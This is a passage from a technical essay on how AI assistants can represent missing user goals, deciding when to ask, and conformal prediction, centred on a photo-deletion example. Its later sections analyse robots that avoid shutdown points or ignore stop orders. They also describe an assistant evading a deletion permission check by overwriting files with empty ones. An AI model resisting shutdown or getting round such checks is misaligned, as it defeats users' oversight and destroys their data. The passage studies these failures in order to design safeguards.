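In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one response at a time. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on poems written by a 70-billion-parameter model at successive stages of its training. After direct preference optimisation, one-at-a-time prompting kept 23.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8 per cent. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Quality fell when a prompt asked for too many responses at once, so the researchers usually asked for five and repeated the request.

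The probabilities account for more of the gain on some tasks than on others, with the rest coming from asking for a list. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, asking for a plain list raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the average to 3.06.

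Verbalized sampling does less well on factual questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, Llama 8B found 92 per cent of the valid answers with the plain request and 89 per cent with verbalized sampling. GPT-4o found 93 and 78 per cent respectively. An assistant that already asks for several distinct goals in one reply may therefore gain little by also asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does.

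The limit of 0.10 suits the photo example unusually well because it excludes the three common goals and leaves room for the insurance claim. But the time-lapse film, the slideshow and many other rare goals also fall below 0.10, so a list of five may still miss the insurance claim. The assistant would also need a separate request for the common goals. The stated probabilities are the model's guesses about responses, so the assistant still needs evidence of how often users hold each goal before it uses those probabilities as a prior.

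### Asking for different kinds of goal

A prompt can also specify how the candidates should differ. In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a language model playing 20 Questions is prompted to identify features that the answers so far leave open, then vary its candidates along them. The researchers introduced this prompt because sampling candidates independently worked badly. When they asked a model 200 separate times for a random famous person who fitted two earlier answers, most of the replies were one of a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh, even though they had told it to avoid the most famous people.

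For the photo folder, a designer could ask for one goal that needs fewer files, one that needs better files and one that needs every file. The third request leads almost directly to the insurance claim. More generally, the designer could describe the planned action and ask who would be harmed by it. Asking for varied goals depends on the designer choosing the right dimension to vary. If the prompt varied only the audience for the albums (family, friends, colleagues), the list would be longer, but every goal on it would still favour deletion.

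### Training that preserves variety

Prompts have to work with whatever variety a model has left. Annotation-anchored training, the method proposed in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tries to prevent the loss. It has three steps:

1. During pretraining, each passage follows a short list of tags that describe its content, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The model learns to write varied tags as well as text.
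2. During fine-tuning, the examples also contain tags, but the training ignores errors in predicting them. The model learns how to answer given the tags, with little pressure to change which tags it writes.
3. When someone uses the model, it first writes some tags and then an answer that follows them.

For the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, a score for content variety in stories fell from 8.56 to 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. With the new method it fell only to 8.30, which avoided about 85 per cent of the drop. For the smaller models, the method avoided about 73 and 56 per cent of the drop. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same with either method (62.3 and 62.4 per cent for the largest model).

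A designer can't get the full benefit of this method by adding it to a finished model. On a 1-billion-parameter model that had not seen tags during pretraining, the new fine-tuning produced a variety of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference tuning. The tags also describe content, while an assistant would need tags for people's purposes, which documents often leave unstated.

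### Why a more varied list can be worse

All these methods can add goals that nobody has. In the earlier example, the invented goal of a time-lapse film protected the ceiling photos by luck, but invented goals can also cause pointless questions. Suppose the assistant wants to sort the pictures by date, which is worth 4 under every goal that users hold. A varied list also includes "preserve the present order as a work of art", with a probability of 5 per cent and a loss of 60. The assistant values asking at 3.0, more than the burden of 0.5, so it asks permission, which every real user would give.

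A filter that removes implausible goals may not distinguish a goal that nobody has from one that few people have. If it scores goals by how typical they sound, it could remove the insurance claim along with the work of art. But leaving implausible goals in can also do harm, as with Tru-POMDP's flat list.

### New candidates in 20 Questions

An assistant that reopens its list can use the conversation itself to find goals. Filbry and colleagues do this in their animal-guessing version of 20 Questions, with a procedure adapted from *BED-LLM*:

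1. It writes a varied list of at least 15 and up to 50 animals.
2. It proposes questions, and a program picks the one expected to reveal most about which animal is correct.
3. After the answer, the model estimates how likely each animal is to fit all the answers so far. The program removes any animal that scores below 0.2.
4. The model writes new animals based on the questions and answers so far. Those that pass the same test join the list.

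The fourth step deliberately breaks Bayes' rule, which would keep a new animal at its prior probability of zero. All the animals start with equal weight.

The researchers played the game with 40 animals and compared each model with an agent that updated its beliefs by exact calculation. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the true animal was at least 30 percentage points lower than the agent's, and the weakest model almost never identified the animal. Written reasoning narrowed the gap considerably.

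These figures do not measure the effect of reopening the list, because a language model also kept extending the comparison agent's lists. No version of the experiment kept the first list fixed. A further comparison does not measure this effect either. Reasoning models that handled the whole procedure in one prompt did about as well as the full *BED-LLM* program, but they too wrote a new list of possible animals on every turn.

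*BED-LLM* shows that new candidates need checking. With GPT-4o, the full method identified 93 of 100 animals. It identified 25 when Choudhury and colleagues removed the checks and relied on whatever the model proposed from the conversation. Even after being told that a famous person was male, the smaller GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its 15 candidates.

The 100 animals were probably easy to propose because another language model had listed them. GPT-4o scored 64 per cent on a set of objects, professions and mythical creatures taken from the web.

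The filter also relies on the answers being simple. If a yes or no has a probability below 0.2 for a given animal, it is good evidence against that animal. A low probability is weaker evidence when people make remarks, because most users with a given goal won't make any particular remark. For example, the remark about the full disk has a probability of only 0.1 under the insurance goal, so a cutoff of 0.2 would remove that goal even from a complete list.

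### At every step or only when the fit is poor

The 20 Questions procedure proposes new candidates after every answer, as the word-guessing method SIPS does after every move. This gives a missing goal many chances to appear, but it uses more computation and lets in more implausible goals. *BED-LLM* saves some computation by keeping old candidates that still fit and searching again only if fewer than 15 remain. Counting candidates this way would not help the photo assistant, because the remark about the claim is improbable but possible under all three of its goals.

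A better signal is how well the remark fits the list as a whole. Tru-POMDP applies a similar idea to observations of a kitchen, with a threshold on the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. For remarks, the assistant can multiply each goal's probability by the likelihood of the remark and add up the results:

three goals: 0.42 × 0.01 + 0.32 × 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013

four goals: 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.043

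A trigger set at 0.02 would reopen the three-goal list but not the complete one. A designer who doesn't know about the insurance goal can't calculate the figure for the complete list, but can compare the figure for the three-goal list with how well ordinary remarks fit those goals. The remark about the full disk averages 0.27 under the three goals, about 20 times that figure.

Out of 1,000 users, 50 have an insurance claim, and 30 of these would make the remark, as would 12 or 13 of the other 950. About 70 per cent of the alarms would be correct, which is very good for a warning about something the assistant has never considered. But users also make other unusual remarks. If one in ten of the 950 said something harmless that also fell below the threshold, there would be 95 more false alarms, and only about 22 per cent of all alarms would be correct. That rate may still be acceptable, because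 a false alarm takes some computation but need not involve the user.

The more serious failure occurs when a dangerous stand-in for the true goal, such as "choose the clearest pictures for the insurer", hides the poor fit, so the assistant doesn't detect that a goal is missing. An assistant that proposed goals at every step would still have another chance to find the right one. A sensible compromise is to propose new goals when the fit is poor and also before any action the user can't undo.

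Once the assistant reopens the list, the remark makes the missing goal much easier to find. Suppose the tuned model proposes the insurance goal 0.8 per cent of the time before the remark, then updates by Bayes' rule. The goal's share of proposals rises to 27 per cent, and the chance that five samples include it rises from about 4 per cent to 79 per cent. With the same update, a goal that started at one in a million would rise only to about one in 22,000. Real models may respond less reliably, as the two women on the list of men suggest.

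### How much weight to give a late arrival

When an assistant adds a goal to the list late, it has to give the goal a probability that reflects what the user has already said. The consistent method is to estimate the goal's prior as if the conversation had just begun, multiply it by the likelihood of each remark so far given that goal, and rescale the probabilities of all the goals so that they sum to one. For the insurance goal, this gives 71 per cent after the remark about the claim, the same as if the goal had been on the list from the start.

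The next table compares this with other methods. The gain from asking equals the value of deferring when asking carries no burden and the user never makes mistakes.

| Weight given to the insurance goal | Probability after the remark | Average payoff of deleting | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 5%, earlier remark ignored | 0.05 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Prior of 1%, remark counted | 0.32 | −26.2 | 5.3 |
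| Prior of 5%, remark counted | 0.71 | −68.3 | 2.3 |
| Same prior as each of the other three, remark counted | 0.94 | −93.3 | 0.5 |
| Remark counted twice | 0.99 | −98.9 | 0.1 |

The last row shows how easily evidence can be counted twice. The model proposes the insurance goal 71 per cent of the time because the remark is in its input. If the assistant uses that frequency as a prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the same remark, it counts the remark twice. Dividing by the probability of proposing the goal, as SIPS does, avoids this but requires a good estimate of that probability. Choudhury and colleagues considered such a correction but chose equal weights because they found the model's own probabilities far too concentrated on a few candidates.

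If the assistant gives the remark any weight, no method in the table leads it to delete the photos immediately, so a rough prior is enough to save them. But equal priors or double counting give the remark too much weight. The gain from asking then falls below its burden of 0.5, and the assistant leaves the folder alone without asking. That fails the 29 per cent of users who mention a claim but want the pictures deleted.

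A goal added late can also fit the conversation too well, because the model wrote it to explain that conversation. "Tidy the albums on a laptop with a full disk while a claim is in progress" would make every remark so far highly probable, but very few people start with exactly that goal. To get a fair prior, the assistant should show a model only the original request and ask how common the new goal is among people who make that request.

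### When the evidence comes too late

The main objection to reopening the list is that it requires an observation suggesting that a goal is missing, and a confident assistant may act before it gets one. The three-goal photo assistant assigns no value to asking, so it deletes the photos right after the first request. When the user later mentions the claim, perhaps on discovering that the photos are gone, the trigger works and the new goal receives the right weight, but too late to stop the deletion.

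The rules of 20 Questions protect the player from this, because the model has to ask questions, the answers are informative, and a wrong guess uses up only one turn. But a user who wants a folder tidied has no particular reason to mention an insurer, and an assistant that sees no value in asking has no reason to wait for the user to say more. Even if it did wait, and each remark had an independent 60 per cent chance of mentioning the claim, it would still miss the claim for 40 per cent of these users after one remark and about 6 per cent after three.

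The assistant may be able to find evidence of the missing goal without asking the user. Before deleting anything, it has looked through the folder, which contains nine photos of a water-stained ceiling. If it uses those photos to propose goals again, it may well include an insurance claim. This works only if the assistant does this check before every deletion, even when it has no doubts.

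## Ways to keep a reason to defer when the list is incomplete

An assistant may reconsider its list of possible user goals before every deletion and still not find the insurance claim. Designers can therefore give it a reason to ask, or an obligation to stop, that applies even when the true goal is not on the list.

### Reserving probability for an unlisted goal

A catch-all hypothesis is a reserved share of probability for "the goal is none of those listed". Call this share e, and suppose that the planned action costs the user L if the goal is unlisted. The three retained photo goals share the remaining 1 − e, and deletion is worth 8.2 on average under them. If asking is free and the user never errs, the two options are worth:

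deleting at once = (1 − e) × 8.2 − e × L

asking first = (1 − e) × 8.2

As long as deleting at once still looks better than doing nothing, deferring is worth e × L more than deleting at once, where e is the probability that the user has an unlisted goal and L is the loss from deleting if they do. By Theorem 1 of the off-switch game and its converse, deferring is worth nothing without some chance of harm, which the unlisted goal supplies. If L is 100 and each question has a burden of 0.5, the assistant asks whenever e is above 0.005.

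| Reserved probability (e) | Delete at once | Ask first | Value of deferring | Value with a burden of 0.5 and 5% user errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5% | 7.7 | 8.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 10% | −2.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

With 5 per cent held in reserve for unlisted goals, the figures match those of the four-goal assistant, even though insurance is not on the list. If users sometimes err, the reserve must reach about 1 per cent before asking is worthwhile. When the reserve is above 7.6 per cent, deletion looks worse than doing nothing, and the value of deferring becomes (1 − e) × 8.2.

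The reserve should cover only unlisted goals under which the action does harm. For example, making a slideshow may be an unlisted goal, but a user who wants to make one may be glad to lose the blurred pictures. The Good-Turing estimate cannot supply e, because it leaves out goals that the model would never propose and includes harmless ones. Records of what users wanted are better, but justifying a small reserve takes many of them. To be 95 per cent confident that e is below 0.005, a designer would have to check about 600 users and find none with a harmful unlisted goal.

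A catch-all also gives the assistant no idea what to ask about, so an open question, such as "Is there any reason to keep all of these?", works better than asking permission to delete 212 photos.

### What an unlisted goal predicts

The assistant needs to update the reserve as the user talks. Bayes' rule then requires the probability of each remark if the user's goal is not on the list, but knowing only that a goal is unlisted gives no basis for predicting what the user would say. Suppose the reserve is 5 per cent and the user says that some pictures matter for a claim. If the assistant assigns the remark a likelihood of 0.6 under an unlisted goal, the reserve rises to 71 per cent. With a likelihood of 0.01 it falls to 3.8 per cent, and with 0.001 to 0.4 per cent. In the last case deferring is worth only 0.4, less than the burden of a question, so the assistant deletes the pictures even though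 the remark should have stopped it.

Philosophers of science met this problem first, because scientists also choose among known theories that may not include the true one. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reviews two earlier treatments. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis but suggested giving it no numerical prior. In 1992 John Earman described each new theory as "shaved off" the catch-all, taking its prior from the probability reserved there. Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller priors. An assistant could have the same problem in a long conversation. If each newly added goal took half of what remained of a 5 per cent reserve, the fourth would leave about 0.3 per cent, too little to justify another question.

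Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking reserve by never giving it a value. In their example, a food inspector assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 per cent in a careless one. All five dishes the inspector tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion under the first hypothesis and about one in 3,000 under the second, so the inspector should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result is so improbable under both that the inspector thinks of a third possibility, contaminated test strips, which would make every test positive. With equal priors, the third hypothesis is now 3,125 times as probable as the second. The inspector can calculate this ratio without knowing the probability that all three are wrong.

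Ratios are enough for ranking theories, and Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method yields only beliefs conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. An assistant that conditions on its list in this way again gives deferring a value of zero. But it doesn't need an exact figure for the reserve, e, only to know whether e × L exceeds the burden of asking. A designer could forbid e to fall below some minimum, such as 1 per cent, whatever the user says. Another option is to use the frequency of a remark among all users as its likelihood under the catch-all. In the photo example, about 4.3 per cent of users would mention a claim, so a user who mentioned one would raise a reserve of 5 per cent to about 15 per cent. This likelihood is a convention and isn't meant to describe what users with unlisted goals would really say, but it raises the reserve when a remark fits the listed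 goals badly.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn lacks the standard guarantee that beliefs will eventually agree with the true hypothesis once it is on the list. The guarantee fails because false hypotheses can be added endlessly, each made to fit the evidence so far. The paper's repaired version keeps a form of the guarantee by not raising a new hypothesis's probability for explaining old evidence. In the photo example, an insurance goal added after the remark about the claim would then stay at its prior of 5 per cent, still enough to make the assistant ask.

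### Too many questions

If the designer assumes that every action could cause a loss of 100, a large reserve makes the assistant ask constantly. With e at 5 per cent, it would ask even before renaming an album. Designers may be drawn to this assumption because almost any action would ruin some imaginable goal.

A better guide to L is how hard the action is to undo. The assistant should ask when e exceeds the burden of the question divided by L. If the burden is 0.5, the threshold for a permanent deletion with an L of 100 is 0.5 per cent. It is 10 per cent if the pictures go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, where L might be 5, and 50 per cent for renaming an album, where L is 1. An assistant that sets e at 5 per cent would ask only about the permanent deletion.

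Unnecessary questions can also make necessary ones not worth asking, because users get used to approving requests. If users with an unlisted goal then stop a harmful deletion only one time in ten, asking prevents an average loss of 0.5 instead of 5.0, which doesn't outweigh the burden of the question.

### "An option not listed here"

The catch-all calculation requires somebody to choose a figure for e. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, replaces this choice with past cases in which the right answer is known. It turns a model's scores into a set of answers built to contain the right one with a probability chosen in advance. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, uses models that are now old, but later work still builds on its method.

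Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo does the following:

1. A language model writes four different options for the robot's next step. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them.
2. The model reads all five and answers with a single letter. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
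3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the options left. If "not listed" is among them and is correct, the person supplies the right action. If the correct option is not among them, the person halts the robot.

An assistant that borrowed this rule should also ask when "not listed" is the only option left, since it describes no action.

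The threshold comes from a calibration set of 400 scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. For each scenario, KnowNo computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high number means the model did badly. It sorts the 400 numbers from lowest to highest and, for a target of 85 per cent, takes the one in position 341, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, rounded up. If that number is 0.80, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gave the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.25 and "not listed" 0.10, two options would remain and the robot would ask.

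The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its number is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions. The chance that it falls at or below the threshold, so that the correct option stays in the set, is at least 341 ÷ 401, or 85 per cent. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Conformal prediction therefore avoids the philosophers' difficulty, because although the model may give "not listed" a poor score, the calibration set shows how poor such scores tend to be.

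An unlucky calibration set can still produce a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly, so that 99 per cent of possible calibration sets would give the promised success rate. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85 per cent, they calibrate for about 89 per cent. Labelling took them an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closer to its target success rate than any of the alternatives, one of which was to ask the model whether it was certain. Across the experiments, it needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than other methods. When a real robot arm used KnowNo to sort toy food by a person's preferences, which were only partly stated, 76 per cent of its plans succeeded, against a target of 75, and it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps. A simpler method with the same success rate asked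 at 72 per cent of steps, and a robot that never asked succeeded 41 per cent of the time.

A poor model can meet the target only by asking more. GPT-3.5 tended to favour certain letters regardless of the options' content, and KnowNo reached its target with it by asking in 86 per cent of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67 per cent with Google's PaLM 2. In a test where every instruction was ambiguous, KnowNo asked 92 per cent of the time.

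These experiments provide less evidence about rare goals. The researchers generated the scenarios from lists they had written of objects, instructions and meanings, so few of the right answers would have been ones a language model seldom proposes. KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

### Who the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over all scenarios. A photo assistant with a coverage target of 95 per cent could meet it by covering every user who wants storage, tidier albums or fewer poor pictures, and none of the one in twenty who have an insurance claim. Those users each lose 100 when the assistant fails them.

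A higher target limits how badly a small group can fare. At 99 per cent, the assistant may fail 1 user in 100, which is at most a fifth of those with a claim, and at 99.5 per cent that share falls to at most a tenth. To choose the target, the designer would need to know roughly how large the group is. A higher target also means the assistant asks more questions.

The average also includes the scenarios in which the robot asks. Suppose a robot with a target success rate of 85 per cent asks in 60 per cent of scenarios and always gets those right. Its permitted failures, 15 per cent of all scenarios, could all fall in the other 40 per cent, and it would then be wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted alone. Designers therefore need a separate measure of how safe the assistant is when it does not ask.

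*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) scores the unlisted option using the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers not yet sampled. The method samples answers from a language model, groups those with the same meaning, and adds a label, "Everything Else", for all the unsampled answers. Lower scores are better. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, while "Everything Else" scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass and so never scores below 1. The calibrated threshold for including an answer reaches 1 only if the sampled answers alone cannot meet the coverage target.

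Any set that includes "Everything Else" counts as correct, so a method could reach perfect coverage by always including it, but the sets would give the user no useful information. Noorani and colleagues therefore try to include it as rarely as possible. On school mathematics problems with a coverage target of 95 per cent, their sets included it 16 per cent of the time. Two earlier methods, adapted to use the same label, included it 70 and 61 per cent of the time.

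An assistant that might delete something can give too few warnings. If every request produced the same three photo goals, 95 per cent of users would find their goal on the list. That exceeds a target of 90 per cent, so the method would never include "Everything Else", and users with an insurance claim would get no warning. The method treats all omissions alike, whereas the catch-all calculation multiplies the chance of an omission by the harm.

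The method also includes a rule for when to stop sampling. The rule estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, using twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the sample size. In the earlier list of 20 proposals for the photo folder, no goal appeared exactly twice, so the estimated reduction is zero, even though the estimated missing mass was 15 per cent. With so few samples, the stopping rule is also unreliable.

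*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) aims to reduce the number of questions by fine-tuning the model with an extra penalty that applies when the set contains a rival action as well as the correct one. On grid-world tasks with a target of 95 per cent, a small model asked at every step before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7 per cent of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7 per cent. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without help from 41 to 50 per cent. It helped less at higher targets, cutting questions from 3.7 to 1.0 per cent of steps at a target of 85 per cent, but only from 14.4 to 13.3 per cent at a target of 96 per cent. The robot always chose among the same six actions, so its list of options could not omit the right one.

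### When new users differ from old ones

The argument about ranks fails if new cases do not resemble the calibration cases. After a big storm, for example, the share of users with an insurance claim might rise from 5 to 15 per cent. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a result that bounds the loss of coverage by the distance between the old and new distributions of errors. If nothing else about the users changed, the distance here would be 10 percentage points, so coverage could fall from 95 per cent to no lower than 85 per cent. Only the change's effect on the errors matters, so a robot that starts farther from obstacles than it did in calibration may keep its coverage. In tests by Wang and colleagues, coverage stayed above 95 per cent when the keys and boxes of the training tasks were replaced by traffic cones and fire hydrants, although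 no theorem guaranteed this.

Two other papers adjust the calibration to the new cases. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples whose prompts resemble the new one. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this kept coverage closer to the target when the subject changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to, and proves that coverage holds if those estimates meet a particular accuracy condition.

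Both methods work only if unusual users give input that differs from other users' input. Someone with a water-damaged ceiling may type "clean up my photo folder" like everyone else, and neither method can distinguish this user if it uses only the wording. Photos of the ceiling could reveal the difference if the designer included the folder's contents in what the method compares.

Coverage can fall even when the requests stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies language models that see one another's answers. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90 to 74 per cent, because the pressure to agree changed how the model scored the options. On items where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87 to 47 per cent, while the average coverage a designer would monitor stayed at 76 per cent. A designer who lets several models discuss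 a user's goal therefore has to calibrate them during such discussions, including ones where the other models agree on a wrong answer.

### A trial period of obedience

Instead of calibrating on other users, a designer can test the assistant's hypotheses against the orders of the person it works for. Milli and colleagues propose this for the robot described earlier, which infers how much a person values each feature of an outcome and may disobey. For the first B orders, the robot simply obeys. After each one, it also works out which action it would have chosen if that order were the only evidence it had. The rule is then:

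- If the robot would have chosen the ordered action in fewer than 1 − ε of the B cases, it goes on obeying every order.
- Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of what the person wants.

Here ε is a small number that the designer sets. The test relies on how robots behave when they use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the feature weights that make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, such a robot agrees with it if some set of weights would make that order the best one. A robot with the right features should therefore agree almost every time, so frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing.

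In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features earned more reward with the test than without it, and robots with all the right features earned the same either way. Another advantage of the maximum-likelihood robot is that its choices do not change if it misjudges how often people err. A robot that averages over its whole belief, as the photo assistant does, lacks both advantages, and Milli and colleagues do not know of an equally simple test for it.

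The test can find a missing goal only if the orders reveal it. Suppose one in ten of a user's orders, such as "leave the ceiling photos alone", makes no sense under any goal on the list. There is a 35 per cent chance that ten orders would include no such order. If exactly one did appear, agreement would fall to 90 per cent, which still passes if ε is 0.15. If the assistant writes a new list for each request, ten orders about email can't be used to check whether its next list of photo goals is complete.

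*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass the test and still do harm. The person can choose between a good action and a bad one, but the robot's model treats them as a single action. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good one, and the robot predicts every order. Once it acts alone, it carries out the bad one every time. A photo assistant could fail like this if it recorded both "move the duplicates to the archive" and "delete the duplicates" as "remove the duplicates". If the good action were shutting down, the robot could pass the test and afterwards ignore every order to shut down.

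### A stop command that does not depend on goals

Carey argues that a stop command should work even if the designer has made serious mistakes elsewhere, and illustrates this with a small game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, where the two values are equally likely. The person knows the risky action's value and can tell the robot what to do. In 90 per cent of cases, the robot has the correct reward function and only needs to learn whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In the other 10 per cent, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

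The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. Learning cannot correct it, just as it does not correct the three-goal assistant. Half of the faulty cases, or 5 per cent of all cases, end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

Carey then adds a point at which the person can tell the robot to shut down, for a payoff of 0. If the robot treats this order as one more piece of evidence about the person's wishes, nothing improves, since the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from going on. If the designer has hard-coded the robot to obey the order, the person can always ask for the safe action first and shut the robot down if it does something else. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0:

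0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The person need not know what is wrong with the robot, and the robot need not agree that anything is.

The same paper finds several ways this protection can fail. A faulty robot has a reason to avoid the point at which the person can stop it, because it expects people to press the button by mistake now and then. If it can avoid that point, the loss of 50 returns. A designer could reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward leads even a working robot to shut down at once, which makes the game worth 0.

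A subtler remedy, utility indifference, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down that it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the shutdown button has a tiny disadvantage for the robot, but fails if it has a tiny advantage, such as letting the robot use the button's parts for something else. A rule that the robot must defer when it is indifferent does not help much either. The robot would be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so it would always defer, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

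Carey concludes that designers need a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

For the photo assistant, a stop button is of little use if the deletion takes less than a second. A permission check in the operating system could instead block every permanent deletion until the user confirms it. But the three-goal assistant, with a burden of 0.5 and a 5 per cent error rate, expects to lose 0.9 by asking, so it would expect to gain from any way around the check. For instance, it could overwrite the duplicates with empty files, which a check on the delete command would not catch. If the system kept a copy of every file before any program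 changed it, the user could recover files lost through overwriting or a mistaken confirmation, provided the assistant could not erase the copies.
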